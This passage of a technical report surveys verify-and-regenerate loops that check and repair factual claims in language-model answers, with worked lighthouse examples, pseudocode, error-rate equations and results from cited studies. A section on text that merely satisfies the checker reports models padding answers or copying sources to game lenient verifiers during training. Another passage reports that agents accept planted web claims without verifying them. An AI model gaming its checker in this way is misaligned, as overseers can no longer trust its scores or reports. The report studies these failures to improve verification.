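The regenerated answer no longer contains the wrong date, so it would pass a check of the flagged claim alone. But it now describes Carrow Head as the last on its coast, which no passage supports, and it is vaguer about the opening season. The loop therefore has to split every regenerated answer into claims and check them all.

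Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, measured this kind of damage in five research agents, systems that search the web and write long reports. When feedback asked for one missing point, the agents added it more than 90% of the time. But on average, 31% of the points in the first report became weaker or disappeared. Even requests to change only the format damaged 21%. Among the four agents that cite sources, the share of cited claims with support fell by 4 to 27 percentage points in every test with content feedback.

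Later revisions could also undo earlier ones. After three rounds of feedback, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research met only 66% of all the requests made so far. When a separate model handled the revision, the share of covered points damaged in OpenAI's reports fell from 29.6% to 10.7%, but the drop in citation support grew from 22 to 30 points. Asking for several changes at once caused less damage than asking for one, which suggests that a loop should repair all its flagged claims together. However, the feedback in this study mostly requested additions, and the agents used older models such as o4-mini.

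Damage also builds up when models edit a document repeatedly. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had 19 models make a change and then reverse it, so that a perfect model would restore the original. The three best models preserved 94% to 97% of the content after one such pair of edits, but only 72% to 81% after ten. The edits were harder than correcting a date (one split a financial ledger into several files and merged them again), and newer models may do better. But the errors were few, serious and easy to overlook. Basic tools for editing files and running code increased the losses by an average of six percentage points in the four models tested with them.

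### Assembling an answer from verified statements

*VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) restricts regeneration to statements that have already passed a check. The system drafts an answer with citations and discards every sentence that its cited passages do not entail. It then has the model answer the question again from each useful passage separately, checks those sentences too, and attaches a citation to each one that passes. Finally, it instructs the model to combine the surviving sentences, remove repetition and merge citations without changing the sentences' meaning.

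The separate answers help replace the content that deletion removes. In a test with Llama 3 8B on ambiguous factual questions, leaving them out lowered the share of correct short answers found in the output from 41.6% to 38.6%. Leaving out the entailment checks barely changed that share, but it cut the citation score, which combines citation recall and precision, from 77.7 to 68.9. On "how" and "why" questions, all five models covered fewer of the expected points with VeriCite than with ordinary retrieval and citation. VeriCite uses only the passages from its first search, but a loop could search for evidence on a specific claim and add statements from the results before the final step.

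The final step is still a rewrite, so it can introduce new errors. For example, it can merge "the tower opens in May" and "the light became automatic in 1994" into a sentence that implies the tower has opened since 1994. Qian and colleagues describe no entailment check after this step, so such an error could reach the reader.

### Preventing harmful repairs

The most direct safeguard is to leave supported claims alone, as *RAC* does. One version of RAC leaves the whole answer unchanged unless at least one claim is false. RAC also keeps claims that the documents do not mention, because removing them gave worse results in early tests. With only the first two lighthouse passages, it would keep the invented year 1986. A claim-specific search reduces this problem, because it finds the page with 1994, and RAC can then label the claim "false" instead of "not mentioned".

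Chen and colleagues' results show that instructing a model to preserve the rest of the text does not reliably prevent other changes. A program can prevent them by replacing only the flagged sentence and copying everything else unchanged. This fails if a neighbouring sentence depends on the old one, so a few claims may need to be repaired together.

Another safeguard rejects any repair that introduces names, numbers or dates absent from the sources. The Leiden system's final test, which combines this rule with a second entailment check, rejected 773 of the 1,686 proposed rewrites (46%). The rule would block the original 1986, because neither of the first two passages contains it. The rule weakens as the loop retrieves more documents. If the new search also returns the page about the neighbouring light, which was automated in 1986, that year would pass because it now appears in the evidence.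 Comparing each repaired claim only with the passages cited for it would reduce this risk.

The last check should test the merged answer for unsupported claims and contradictions between sentences, even if every repaired sentence has passed separately. In the Homer Simpson example, the corrected number would pass by itself, but the conclusion would not follow from it.

An ordinary entailment check also can't detect a missing claim. To find one, the system can run the checker in reverse, testing whether the new answer entails each previously supported claim. In the regenerated lighthouse answer, "Visitors can climb it in summer" does not entail "Visitors can climb the tower from May to September". The reverse check would flag the lost months, and the loop could restore the original sentence.

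## Who controls the loop and when it stops

When a repair fails its final check, the system must either try again or return the answer it has. A fixed program can make that choice, or the model can make it as part of its own reasoning. The checks can also run sentence by sentence while the model writes, instead of after it has finished.

### A fixed program

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) describes an early fixed loop. The model first answers from memory. It then looks for problems in its answer, choosing its own Google queries and reading up to 400 characters of the top page for each. The critique goes into the prompt for a new answer. The program allows three corrections, a limit the model can't extend, and ends early if the answer stays the same twice in a row.

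Across three sets of questions, CRITIC raised ChatGPT's F1 score by an average of 7.7 points. When the model had to invent the search results, the gain was 2.3 points. Some of the larger gain comes from having documents at all, because the first answers used none.

*Doctor-RAG* uses a fixed program with four branches to keep the reasoning before an error and redo the rest. A small trained model reads the full record of a failed answer and identifies the first faulty step and the type of error, which determines the repair.

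| Diagnosis | What went wrong | Repair | Answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | The answer is right but in the wrong form | Rewrite the final answer | 39.5% |
| Reasoning | The evidence was sufficient but the conclusion was wrong | Reason again from the faulty step | 24.1% |
| Retriever | A sound query missed the evidence | Reword the query and fetch more passages | 17.1% |
| Search | The query rested on a mistake | Make a new plan from that point | 13.1% |

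The easiest type of failure to repair involves no factual error, and the two types that need new evidence are the hardest. Across six combinations of agent and model, *Doctor-RAG* corrected 12% to 23% of failed answers, compared with 7% to 17% for starting over. But the test included only answers already known to be wrong, so it didn't measure how many correct answers the method would spoil. In practice, a checker would have to choose which answers to repair, and it would mistakenly include some correct ones.

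### Checking while the model writes

*EVER* (Kang, Ni and Yao, 2023) runs the loop while the model is writing. The model writes one sentence, lists its dates, numbers, places and other checkable details, and turns each into a yes-or-no question. In the versions that use retrieval, it gathers evidence for every question, whether or not anything has failed, and labels each detail true, false or "not enough information". It corrects false details from the evidence. If the evidence doesn't settle a detail, it rewrites the whole sentence. The new sentence goes through the same check before the model starts the next one.

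EVER corrects errors during generation to stop one error from causing others. For example, a model that wrongly writes that the Carrow Head light became automatic in 1986 might use that year to calculate that the lighthouse had keepers for 115 years. EVER would correct the year before the model made the calculation. Ko, Baek and Hwang also observed in *Efficient Real-time Refinement of Language Model Text Generation* that early errors make later ones more likely.

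There is only weak evidence that correcting each step during generation helps. EVER answered 42.3% of HotpotQA questions correctly and CRITIC 40.3%, a difference that Kang and colleagues attribute to correcting one step at a time. But the CRITIC figure comes from the earlier paper, and CRITIC used Google while EVER used passages supplied with the dataset. In the *Doctor-RAG* tests, a method that verified reasoning steps in order corrected fewer answers than starting over in all six combinations. That method worked on finished answers, so this result isn't a direct test of EVER either.

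Other systems work closer to the level of single words. Guo, Yang and colleagues, in *DSVD*, build error detection and correction into how the model picks its next word. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, aim to catch invented names as they appear, with little computation.

### An agent that decides for itself

An agent chooses its next action based on what it has gathered so far. Mishra and colleagues list the choices as searching, reasoning, using another tool or stopping, with a limit on the number of steps in case the agent doesn't choose to stop.

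*PANINI-DR* (Turali, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) combines an agent with compulsory checks. A central agent has the question broken into subquestions and assigns each to a researcher agent, which decides what to search for and read. A proposed answer enters the shared record only after a program checks its type and citations and a separate verifier examines its evidence. The verifier judges whether the cited passages support the answer and whether they rule out plausible alternatives. If either test fails, the researcher gets an explanation and can search again, normally up to five times.

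The paper's example is a question about how old the US president's wife was when the Camp David Accords were signed. If a researcher names Reagan instead of Carter, later searches can return accurate facts about the wrong woman. A check on the final age might then miss the error, because the birth date and the arithmetic would both be correct.

Some newer agents learn to check their own work. For *Sage-A1.5* (2026), a supervisor model added checks to the training examples where an agent was repeating searches, making no progress or reaching an important conclusion. The developers then removed the supervisor's messages, leaving the checks in the agent's own reasoning. *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an outside verifier to score queries and search results during training, then discards it.

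### An outside checker for a model that already searches

In 2023, Gou and colleagues tested whether a separate checker helps a model that already searches while it reasons, since the checker might only repeat the model's work. They added CRITIC to a ChatGPT agent that alternated between reasoning and searching. The F1 score rose from 64.8 to 72.2 on one set of questions and from 69.8 to 81.8 on another, but did not improve on the third. On the second set, the agent alone had scored about nine points below the same model without search, so much of the gain there made up for bad searching.

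In a more recent study, Turali and colleagues ran PANINI-DR with and without the verifier and citation checks, keeping the model and search tools the same. With the checks, accuracy rose from 57.3% to 73.3% on 150 hard research questions and from 69.5% to 79.5% on 200 easier ones. The checks also prompted more research, and the median amount of text sent to the model on the hard questions more than doubled. Extra computation alone may not explain the gain. A rival system that ran eight times per question and took the most common answer used slightly more computation and reached 64.7%. But that system differs in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the verifier's effect.

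Some evidence also suggests that agents left to themselves don't check enough. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) followed ten models that had read planted web pages. Agents that accepted a planted claim rarely later verified it independently, and those that did verify it didn't always change their conclusion. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) raises the possibility that an agent guesses an answer from memory and then searches mainly to confirm it.

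The case for an outside checker is therefore fairly good for models like gpt-oss-120b, the 2025 open model used in PANINI-DR. None of these studies isolates the effect of a checker on the strongest models of late 2026, which may make fewer errors for it to find.

### A bounded loop in pseudocode

The program below shows a simple bounded loop. Its state consists of the current draft, the claims in it, a verdict on each claim, the passages seen so far and the number of rounds left.

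```
passages    = search(question)
draft       = write(question, passages)
claims      = split(draft)
verdicts    = check(claims, passages)
rounds_left = 3
reason      = "all claims pass"

while any verdict is not "supported":
    if rounds_left == 0:
        reason = "budget spent"
        break
    rounds_left = rounds_left - 1

    new = search(failed claims) - passages
    if new is empty and no verdict is "contradicted":
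        reason = "no new passages"
        break

    passages = passages + new
    verdicts = check(claims, passages)
    if all verdicts are "supported":
        break

    new_draft    = repair(draft, claims, verdicts, passages)
    new_claims   = split(new_draft)
    new_verdicts = check(new_claims, passages)
    if new_draft is not better than draft:
        reason = "no improvement"
        break
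    draft, claims, verdicts = new_draft, new_claims, new_verdicts

return finish(draft, claims, verdicts, reason)
```

For the lighthouse answer, the first check flags 1986, and the search adds the page with 1994. The program then rechecks the old draft against the larger set of passages, because a claim that failed only for lack of evidence may now pass and need no repair. Checking the old and new drafts against the same evidence also makes the comparison between them fair. Here 1986 changes from "not mentioned" to "contradicted", the repair replaces it with 1994, and the loop ends with two rounds unused.

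A new draft should count as "better" only if fewer claims fail and no supported claim has disappeared, because a program that counted only failed claims would accept an empty draft.

### What each stopping rule can miss

Stopping when all claims pass is only as reliable as the checker. It also says nothing about claims the answer should contain but doesn't.

Stopping when a search finds no new passages avoids pointless rewriting. But a search can keep returning new pages about other lighthouses, so the program should count a passage as new only if it is relevant to the failed claim. The rule also needs the exception in the pseudocode, because evidence that contradicts a claim may already contain the correction.

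"No improvement" can mean that the score has stopped rising or, as in CRITIC, that the answer has stopped changing. An unchanged answer may be a mistake the model keeps making. A score that falls in one round may also rise in the next. On HotpotQA, EVER's F1 score was 58.1 after one round, 57.8 after two and 59.4 after three, though changes this small may be chance.

A budget guarantees that the loop ends, but the results depend on whether each agent has its own budget or all agents share one. PANINI-DR normally gives each researcher agent 20 turns. When all the agents working on a question had to share 20 turns, 71 of the 150 hard questions got no answer and accuracy fell from 73.3% to 31.3%.

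### HALT: stop when the evidence is complete

*HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) bases the stopping decision on the evidence alone. Before searching, the system lists the facts the question requires, one for each step of reasoning. After each search, a small trained model compares every new sentence with every required fact and labels each pair a match, a partial match or no match. The system keeps the best label for each fact and stops searching once every fact has a match.

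In the tests, an agent could search up to eight times to answer questions that need facts from several passages. One version took the required facts from the datasets' own annotations, which a real system wouldn't have. In the other, a language model with 3 billion parameters generated them from the question. The table shows the results for an agent that also has 3 billion parameters.

| Questions | Average searches without HALT | Reduction, annotated facts | Reduction, generated facts | Change in accuracy, annotated facts |
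|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 5.52 | 37% | 17% | +1.5 points |
| HotpotQA | 5.71 | 45% | 18% | −0.9 points |
| MuSiQue | 5.56 | 20% | 2% | +0.3 points |

With generated facts, the tests ruled out an accuracy loss of more than two points on all three datasets. With annotated facts, they could not rule out a loss that large on HotpotQA. The requirement that every fact match also matters, because a rule that needed only one match would have stopped after the first search on 77% of HotpotQA questions.

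An agent with 7 billion parameters had the opposite problem: it stopped too soon. It stopped by itself on almost every question, but HALT had not found all the required facts on 51% to 79% of them, depending on the dataset. Roh and Han made the agent continue on those questions. Accuracy over all questions rose by 8.2 points on HotpotQA, 2.7 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 4.3 on MuSiQue, and by nearly as much with generated facts. On the HotpotQA questions where the agent had stopped too soon, it answered 32.3% correctly when it continued until the facts were complete, slightly more than when it used all eight searches (31.1%).

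The models were small, and the main tests used a limited pool of passages that included the right ones. The matching is also imperfect. When Roh and Han gave the system the required facts for a different question, it still stopped on 19.6% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 67.6% with the correct facts.

HALT checks evidence before an answer is written, so it would need to be adapted for a verify-and-regenerate loop. The required fact should be written without a value, as "the year the Carrow Head light became automatic". If it were the flagged claim itself, which gives the wrong year, 1986, no accurate document could match it and the search would run to its limit.

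### Why the last draft may not be the best

A loop that always returns its latest draft can discard a correct answer. Gou and colleagues also ran CRITIC in an idealized form that revised only wrong answers. With ChatGPT, this form answered 69.6% of AmbigNQ questions correctly, compared with 62.0% for the ordinary loop. Each test had 500 questions, so the ordinary loop replaced a right answer with a wrong one in about 38 cases on AmbigNQ, 29 on TriviaQA and 20 on HotpotQA.

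Extra rounds bring little benefit to offset such losses. Kang and colleagues ran EVER on biographies for one, two, three and four rounds and got FActScores of 94.5%, 94.7%, 95.2% and 93.8%, respectively. Gou and colleagues found that two or three rounds gave most of the benefit.

PANINI-DR shows a larger drop. Turali and colleagues varied how many times a researcher could retry after a failed check. When the retries run out, the system can record the finding with a warning.

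| Maximum retries | Accuracy | Findings with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.3% | 128 of 773 |
| 2 | 72.0% | 27 of 636 |
| 5 | 73.3% | 2 of 666 |
| 10 | 66.0% | 0 of 673 |

With ten retries, every recorded finding was free of warnings, yet the system answered 11 fewer questions correctly than with five. Three runs at the five-retry setting differed by only three correct answers, so chance is probably not the whole explanation. Long disputes over one finding may have used up turns that the researcher needed elsewhere. Some of the later findings may also have passed the check while still being wrong.

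The pseudocode guards against this by replacing a draft only when the checker rates the new one as better, so the protection depends on the accuracy of the checker's ratings.

### Text that merely satisfies the checker

Each new attempt gives the model another chance to get an unsupported claim past the checker. The Leiden checker described earlier missed about 14% of unsupported claims. Suppose no evidence for a claim exists, and the model keeps writing new unsupported versions, each with an independent 14% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 36% after three attempts and 53% after five. Real attempts are not independent, but a loop that stops at the first pass will always select for the checker's mistakes.

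In the PANINI-DR records, the verifier approved 101 proposals that followed a rejection. In 77 of them, the researcher had changed the answer or the cited sources, as intended. The other 24 kept the same answer and citations, so the verifier reversed its verdict without any apparent change in what it was judging. Some of the earlier rejections may have been false alarms.

*When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (2026) tested the problem more directly, with an agent that designs machine-learning systems and explains its choices. When the agent could consult the checker before committing, it kept the claims that passed, but a separate measure of their faithfulness fell, and the scores inside the loop did not show the decline. The experiment covered only six tasks, and the way the checker scores small designs may explain part of the result.

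Most of the other evidence comes from training, where a checker's score is the reward and the model changes over thousands of examples. Training puts much more pressure on the checker than three rounds of rewriting do, but it shows what kinds of text a checker rewards. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and Gangadharan (2026) built a task whose true score they could calculate exactly. Under one lenient checker, the model learned to pad its answers. The checker's score reached 0.940, while true faithfulness fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

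Padding can also consist of true statements. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that one training method rewarded supported but irrelevant claims, so the model added filler. In *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), models raised their faithfulness scores by copying the sources, and common defences only shifted the problem. The lighthouse answer's score could rise in the same ways if the model added that Carrow Head has a lighthouse or pasted in the heritage register.

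Such training can work. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), rewarding faithful reasoning made a search agent more faithful and raised its accuracy on multi-step questions from 36.1% to 38.0%. The training becomes risky when the checker doesn't measure what the reader needs.

As precautions, a loop can keep the number of rounds low and have the final draft judged by a checker that played no part in the rewriting. The repair prompt can specify what evidence is missing instead of only reporting a failure. *Copying Is Not Grounding* also suggests testing for filler by checking each sentence against the question alone. "Carrow Head has a lighthouse" follows from the visitor's question, so it should earn no credit.

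### When claims still fail

If claims still fail verification when the loop ends, the system can omit them, mark them or decline to answer. Omission has the drawbacks of deletion described earlier and also hides the gap from the reader.

EVER marks what it can't verify in long answers as "not sure". Kang and colleagues had people examine 300 details labeled "not enough information". In 65% of them the point was missing from the evidence, in 15% it required a further inference, and in 9% it was a matter of opinion. The remaining 11% were checker errors. A single warning covers all of these, so a more specific one would help readers. For the lighthouse, the answer could state that the light is now automatic but that the retrieved sources give no date.

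EVER can abstain on short questions. On TriviaQA, GPT-3.5 with ordinary retrieval answered 71.3% of questions correctly. When its instructions allowed it to say "I don't know", it declined 14.7% of questions and was right on 79.2% of the rest, or 67.6% of all questions. By checking and repairing answers before giving up, EVER reduced refusals to 5.3% and was right on 82.3% of the rest, or 77.9% of all questions.

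A strict rule for abstaining can withhold many correct answers. When PANINI-DR runs out of attempts, it writes a last answer from whatever evidence it has collected. Withholding these 60 answers would have lowered accuracy from 73.3% to 46.7%, so about 40 of them were right. HALT's rule would be even stricter. When the agent had to search all of Wikipedia, HALT found every required fact for only 6.4% of HotpotQA questions. Accuracy on those questions was 39.1%, compared with 10.9% overall, but answering only them would have kept about 25 of the 109 correct answers.

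Whether to withhold or show doubtful answers depends on the use. A system for drug doses might withhold 40 right answers to avoid showing 20 wrong ones, while a research assistant would do better to show all 60 with a warning.

Commercial groundedness services have generally covered only part of the loop. In 2024, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails scored an answer against a supplied source and could block it. Google's grounding check returned a support score and citations. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety flagged unsupported text and could also rewrite it from the supplied documents. None of these functions searched for new evidence about a failed claim, so developers who wanted that step had to build it themselves. Later versions may do more.

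## What determines how many errors a loop removes

A loop removes an error only if the checker flags the faulty claim and the repair succeeds. It adds an error if the checker flags a correct claim and the repair spoils it. Polat and colleagues, who found the band-gap mismatch described earlier, combine the two effects in one equation:

> e₁ = e₀ × (1 − rd × rp) + (1 − e₀) × φ × ρ

| Symbol | Meaning |
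|---|---|
| e₀, e₁ | Share of claims that are wrong before and after correction |
| rd | Detection recall, the share of wrong claims that the checker flags |
| rp | Repair success, the share of flagged wrong claims that the repair makes right |
| φ | False-alarm rate, the share of correct claims that the checker flags |
| ρ | Break rate, the share of needless repairs that turn a correct claim into a wrong one |

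The first term covers wrong claims that stay wrong. A wrong claim is corrected only if the checker flags it and the repair works, which has probability rd × rp. The second term covers correct claims that become wrong. This happens only if the checker flags the claim and the repair breaks it, which has probability φ × ρ. Every claim starts out either correct or wrong, so the two terms cover all the remaining errors.

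The equation assumes that the loop leaves unflagged claims unchanged and neither adds nor removes claims, so it fits a loop that edits single sentences better than one that regenerates the whole answer. "Wrong" can also mean "unsupported", as long as every rate uses the same definition.

### Two worked cases

For molecular formulas, Polat and colleagues measured a starting error rate of 0.22, a recall of 0.82 and a repair success of 0.97. At these rates, 220 of every 1,000 formulas start wrong, the checker flags 180 of them, and the model corrects 175. That leaves 45 wrong formulas, of which the checker missed 40 and the model failed to repair five. The predicted error rate is 4.5% if needless repairs do no harm, and the observed rate was about 4%.

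A loop can make a draft worse when few of its claims are wrong to begin with. Suppose 2% of claims are wrong, the checker catches half of them, and 90% of repairs succeed. The checker also flags 27% of correct claims, and 5% of those needless repairs introduce an error. Out of 10,000 claims, 200 start wrong and the loop fixes 90, leaving 110. It also flags 2,646 of the 9,800 correct claims and breaks 132 of them. The draft ends with 242 wrong claims, or 2.4%, up from 2%.

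The 27% is the only measured value in this example. It comes from the Leiden checker in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, which also caught 86% of unsupported claims. If the example used that recall and kept its other assumptions, the error rate would fall slightly, to 1.8%.

### The break-even rate

The loop does no net good or harm when the errors it removes equal the errors it adds:

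> e₀ × rd × rp = (1 − e₀) × φ × ρ

Solving for e₀ gives the break-even starting rate:

> e₀ = φρ / (rd·rp + φρ)

In the second case, the break-even error rate is 0.0135 / 0.4635, or 2.9%. The loop makes drafts with a lower error rate worse on average. In the legal answers that Das and colleagues tested, between 1.2% and 5.6% of claims were unsupported, so real drafts can fall above or below such a threshold.

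Reitich's *Correction and Corruption* (2026) reaches the same condition with two rates: the share of wrong answers that a step corrects and the share of right answers that it breaks. For the step to reduce errors overall, the first rate must be more than three times the second if 75% of answers start out right, and more than 19 times the second if 95% do. At 95%, a step that breaks more than one in 19 right answers does net harm even if it corrects every wrong one.

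The break rate also depends on what the model reads during the repair. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 when it saw only the task and its own program, and 100 when it also saw material written by another model. Retrieved passages could similarly lead a model to break a claim that needed no repair, though the experiment did not test them.

The equation also helps choose between checkers that make different errors, such as Decider and GPT-6 Sol. The table uses their whole-answer recall and false-alarm rates, given earlier, and assumes that 90% of repairs succeed and 5% of needless repairs introduce an error.

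| Faulty answers at the start | After a loop with Decider | After a loop with GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 20% | 7.8% | 4.2% |

Under these assumptions, Decider is the better choice for drafts that are already good and GPT-6 Sol for poor ones.

### The chemistry results

Polat and colleagues had four models answer 528 prompts about molecules and crystals from memory. A program then extracted facts such as molecular formulas from the answers and compared them with databases, including PubChem, a public collection of chemical compounds. The program supplied the reference value only when a fact failed the check, which kept the number of lookups low, and the model then answered again. Because the first answers used no retrieval, the study measures improvement over answering from memory, not over single-pass generation with retrieval.

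| Model | Wrong formulas before | Wrong formulas after | Net formulas corrected | Net formation energies corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 46% | 1% | 58 | 1 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 20% | 2% | 23 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 8% | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 0% | 0 | 3 |

The models with the most wrong formulas gained the most from the loop. Errors were concentrated in obscure compounds, and the error rate ranged from zero for the best-known group to 58% for the most recent. But a high error rate leads to large gains only if the checker catches the errors. Qwen3-235B gave the wrong formation energy 59% of the time, and the checker caught none of its 57 errors.

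Across the types of fact, repair success stayed between 80% and 97%, while recall ranged from 19% to 94%. Polat and colleagues conclude that detection is the bottleneck. Detection sometimes failed for trivial reasons. Claude Haiku 4.5, which they tested separately, got half its formulas wrong, but the program couldn't read the subscript characters it used, so the loop corrected almost nothing.

Repair success was high partly because the checker and the grader used the same databases, so the model only had to copy the value it received. A loop that searches text has to find the value first. If the search succeeds for 60% of flagged claims and the model uses the result correctly 97% of the time, repair success is about 58%.

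The close match between the predicted 4.5% and the observed 4% is also partly luck, because two errors in the calculation nearly cancel. The calculation left out formulas that went from right to wrong. Six of the 444 formulas that the researchers could compare did so, which adds 1.4 percentage points. The two rates also imply that 80% of the wrong formulas would become right, but about 88% did (86 formulas).

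The mismatch is larger for formation energies. Of 116 wrong values, 45 became right, but at the published rates flags could explain at most about 21 of those corrections. Another 18 values that had been correct became wrong. The loop wrote its own draft instead of editing the baseline answer, so many values probably changed between runs without any flag.

On 35 physical constants, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 started with every answer right, so the loop could only lower their accuracy. It fell to 97% and 94% because of the outdated reference value described earlier. An early analysis had shown a large gain on the constants, from 84% to 99% across the four models. Most of that gain was false because the program had dropped the exponents from correct values and counted them as errors. The loop had only made the models rewrite the same values in a form the program could read.

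Correcting facts doesn't always correct the answer that depends on them. In 52 tasks, such as calculating a molar mass from a formula, accuracy was 83% without the loop and 80% with it, a difference that could be chance. In an audit, 203 of 205 flags concerned facts that didn't affect the answer. When the program also calculated the final quantity and supplied it if the model's answer didn't match, accuracy rose to 90%.

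### Correction without outside evidence

A flag helps much less if it doesn't give the model a new fact. Polat and colleagues added a second detector that sampled eight answers and flagged a value when the samples disagreed. This raised recall on formation energies from 19% to about 94%, but the error rate stayed the same or rose slightly. The detector flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct values, and without a reference, the models often replaced one wrong value with another. Only 46% of the flagged values were correct after regeneration.

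They also tested two methods that use no outside evidence. In self-critique, the model reviews and revises its own answer. Self-critique changed the error rates for formulas and crystal structures by at most one percentage point. For formation energies, it corrected 35 answers but introduced errors into 55 others, raising the error rate from 31% to 38%.

The other method was Chain-of-Verification, in which the model drafts an answer, writes questions about its own claims, answers them separately and revises the draft. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) states the key assumption that a suitably prompted model can check its own work. In the chemistry test, the error rate fell from 21.7% to 18.8% for formulas and rose from 5.8% to 6.0% for crystal structures. For formation energies, it fell from 31.3% to 29.5%, after an adjustment for minus signs the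 program had misread.

To check the lighthouse answer, the model would generate a question about when the Carrow Head light became automatic, then answer it from the same memory that produced 1986. Joseph warns that the method can confirm wrong answers in this way.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models struggle to correct their reasoning without outside feedback. In one of their tests, GPT-4 solved 191 of 200 mathematics problems at first, but only 183 after reviewing its answers. Reitich points out that nine answers were wrong at first, so GPT-4 must have changed between eight and 17 correct answers to wrong ones.

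Self-correction can work when the question contains everything needed to check the answer. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested it on logic puzzles in which a model must choose true or false for each variable so that a formula holds. Solutions to these puzzles are hard to find but easy to check. A second look removed 66% of the errors on average and turned at most 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong. On harder reasoning and knowledge questions, it turned up to 13.25% of all answers from right to wrong.

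By the same logic, a model that rereads its passages may notice that it copied a height incorrectly.

### Why rounds do not multiply

Most of the errors left after the first round are ones the checker missed, and it will probably miss them again if given the same claim and the same evidence. If each round instead had an independent chance of catching every remaining error, a second round at the formula rates would cut errors from 4.5% to 0.9%, and a third to 0.2%.

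*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026), a study of systems in which a checker decides when to call a stronger model, divides errors into those the checker can detect and those in its blind spot. Repeated correction reduces the number of detectable errors but leaves most of those in the blind spot. If all 40 missed errors in the example of 1,000 formulas are in the blind spot, later rounds can fix only the five failed repairs, and the error rate never falls below 4%.

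False alarms can introduce new errors in every round. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* that if the chances of fixing a wrong answer and keeping a right one stay constant, accuracy approaches a limit that doesn't depend on where it started. The error rate at that limit is this report's break-even rate.

With the rates from the second worked case, a draft's error rate would fall from 22% to 13.2%, 8.4% and 5.9% over three rounds, but a draft that started at 2% would rise to 2.4%, 2.6% and 2.8%. With further rounds, both would approach 2.9%.

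Yang and colleagues found that this theory fitted five rounds of self-correction well across eight models and eight datasets, but they only asked the models each question again, without outside evidence. The rates also don't always stay constant. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that, as models repeatedly checked their own answers, they flagged more of the wrong ones but recognized fewer of the right ones as right, and overall they made more answers wrong than they corrected.

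The number of errors a loop removes also depends on the kind of error. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 had corrected 68% of its errors by the third round, while a DeepSeek model corrected 20% in the first round and did not improve after that. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's. The paper suggests that stronger models make fewer errors, but ones that are harder to correct.

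Combining the rates of successive steps can also give a poor forecast. Reitich measured the rates of two steps on some samples of problems and combined them to predict the results on another sample. For pairs of linear equations, the prediction was off by 12 percentage points with a single set of rates, but by less than two points with separate rates for each type of problem.

Running a new search in each round, instead of rechecking the same passages, can make the rounds less dependent on one another because the checker reads different evidence. A different checker may also help, since it may miss different errors.

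### From database lookups to free text

Comparing a formula with a database entry is much simpler than deciding whether a paragraph supports a sentence. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) provides data for a rough comparison. GPT-5.4 answered 160 cardiology questions from memory, and GPT-4.1 mini compared each claim with five passages from European guidelines. When GPT-4.1 mini labeled a claim as contradicted by a passage, GPT-5.4 rewrote the answer, up to three times. The researchers then examined all 606 claims flagged in the first pass, a total that includes repeats across runs and search settings.

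The table sets their results beside those for chemical formulas. Figures with "about" are estimates from the published counts.

| Rate | Formulas checked in databases | Claims checked against guideline passages |
|---|---|---|
| Starting error rate | 22% | about 5% |
| Detection recall | 82% | about 39% |
| Repair success | 97% | 64% |
| False-alarm rate | about 25% | about 2% |
| Break rate | about 7% | 20% |
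| Break-even starting rate | about 2% | about 1% |

The guideline checker raises few false alarms partly because it flags only claims that contradict the passages and accepts claims that the passages do not mention. A loop that flags every unsupported claim would probably raise more false alarms. Even so, only 284 of the guideline checker's 606 flags were real errors. The checker was wrong in 235 cases, and the rest involved correct claims from other sources or a different version of the guideline.

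A false alarm is also more dangerous in free text. In the chemistry loop, the model receives the reference value and can usually restore a correct formula, whereas in the cardiology loop the model receives a mistaken objection and tries to satisfy it. Of 75 distinct claims that the checker had wrongly flagged, 15 ended up wrong. Corrections introduced 17 of the 49 real errors that were still flagged in the final answers.

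Many errors were easy to miss in a quick comparison. Two-thirds of the confirmed errors involved an altered number or a change in the strength or logic of a recommendation, such as "is recommended" where the guideline has "should be considered". To look for missed errors, a physician reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the checker's verdicts and found five wrong. After weighting the sample, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of all accepted claims, or about 452 of 14,274, were wrong, which is more errors than the checker caught.

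With these rates, the equation implies that the loop would lower the error rate from about 4.9% to 4.0%, removing less than a fifth of the errors. The estimate of missed errors is uncertain, and across its published range the reduction would be between 11% and 36%. Masimov and colleagues report a roughly tenfold reduction, but that figure excludes errors the checker never flagged.

Better retrieval helped somewhat. Over three runs, the system found 47 of the 59 distinct errors that the researchers had confirmed (80%) when it searched only the relevant section of the relevant guideline, and 42 (71%) when it searched all the guidelines. A single run found only 36% to 41%. But each run seems to have started from a newly written answer, so some of the misses may be errors that the model did not make in that run. The 59 also include only errors that at least one run flagged, so these percentages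 exclude any errors that every run missed.

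## Measured reductions compared with single-pass generation

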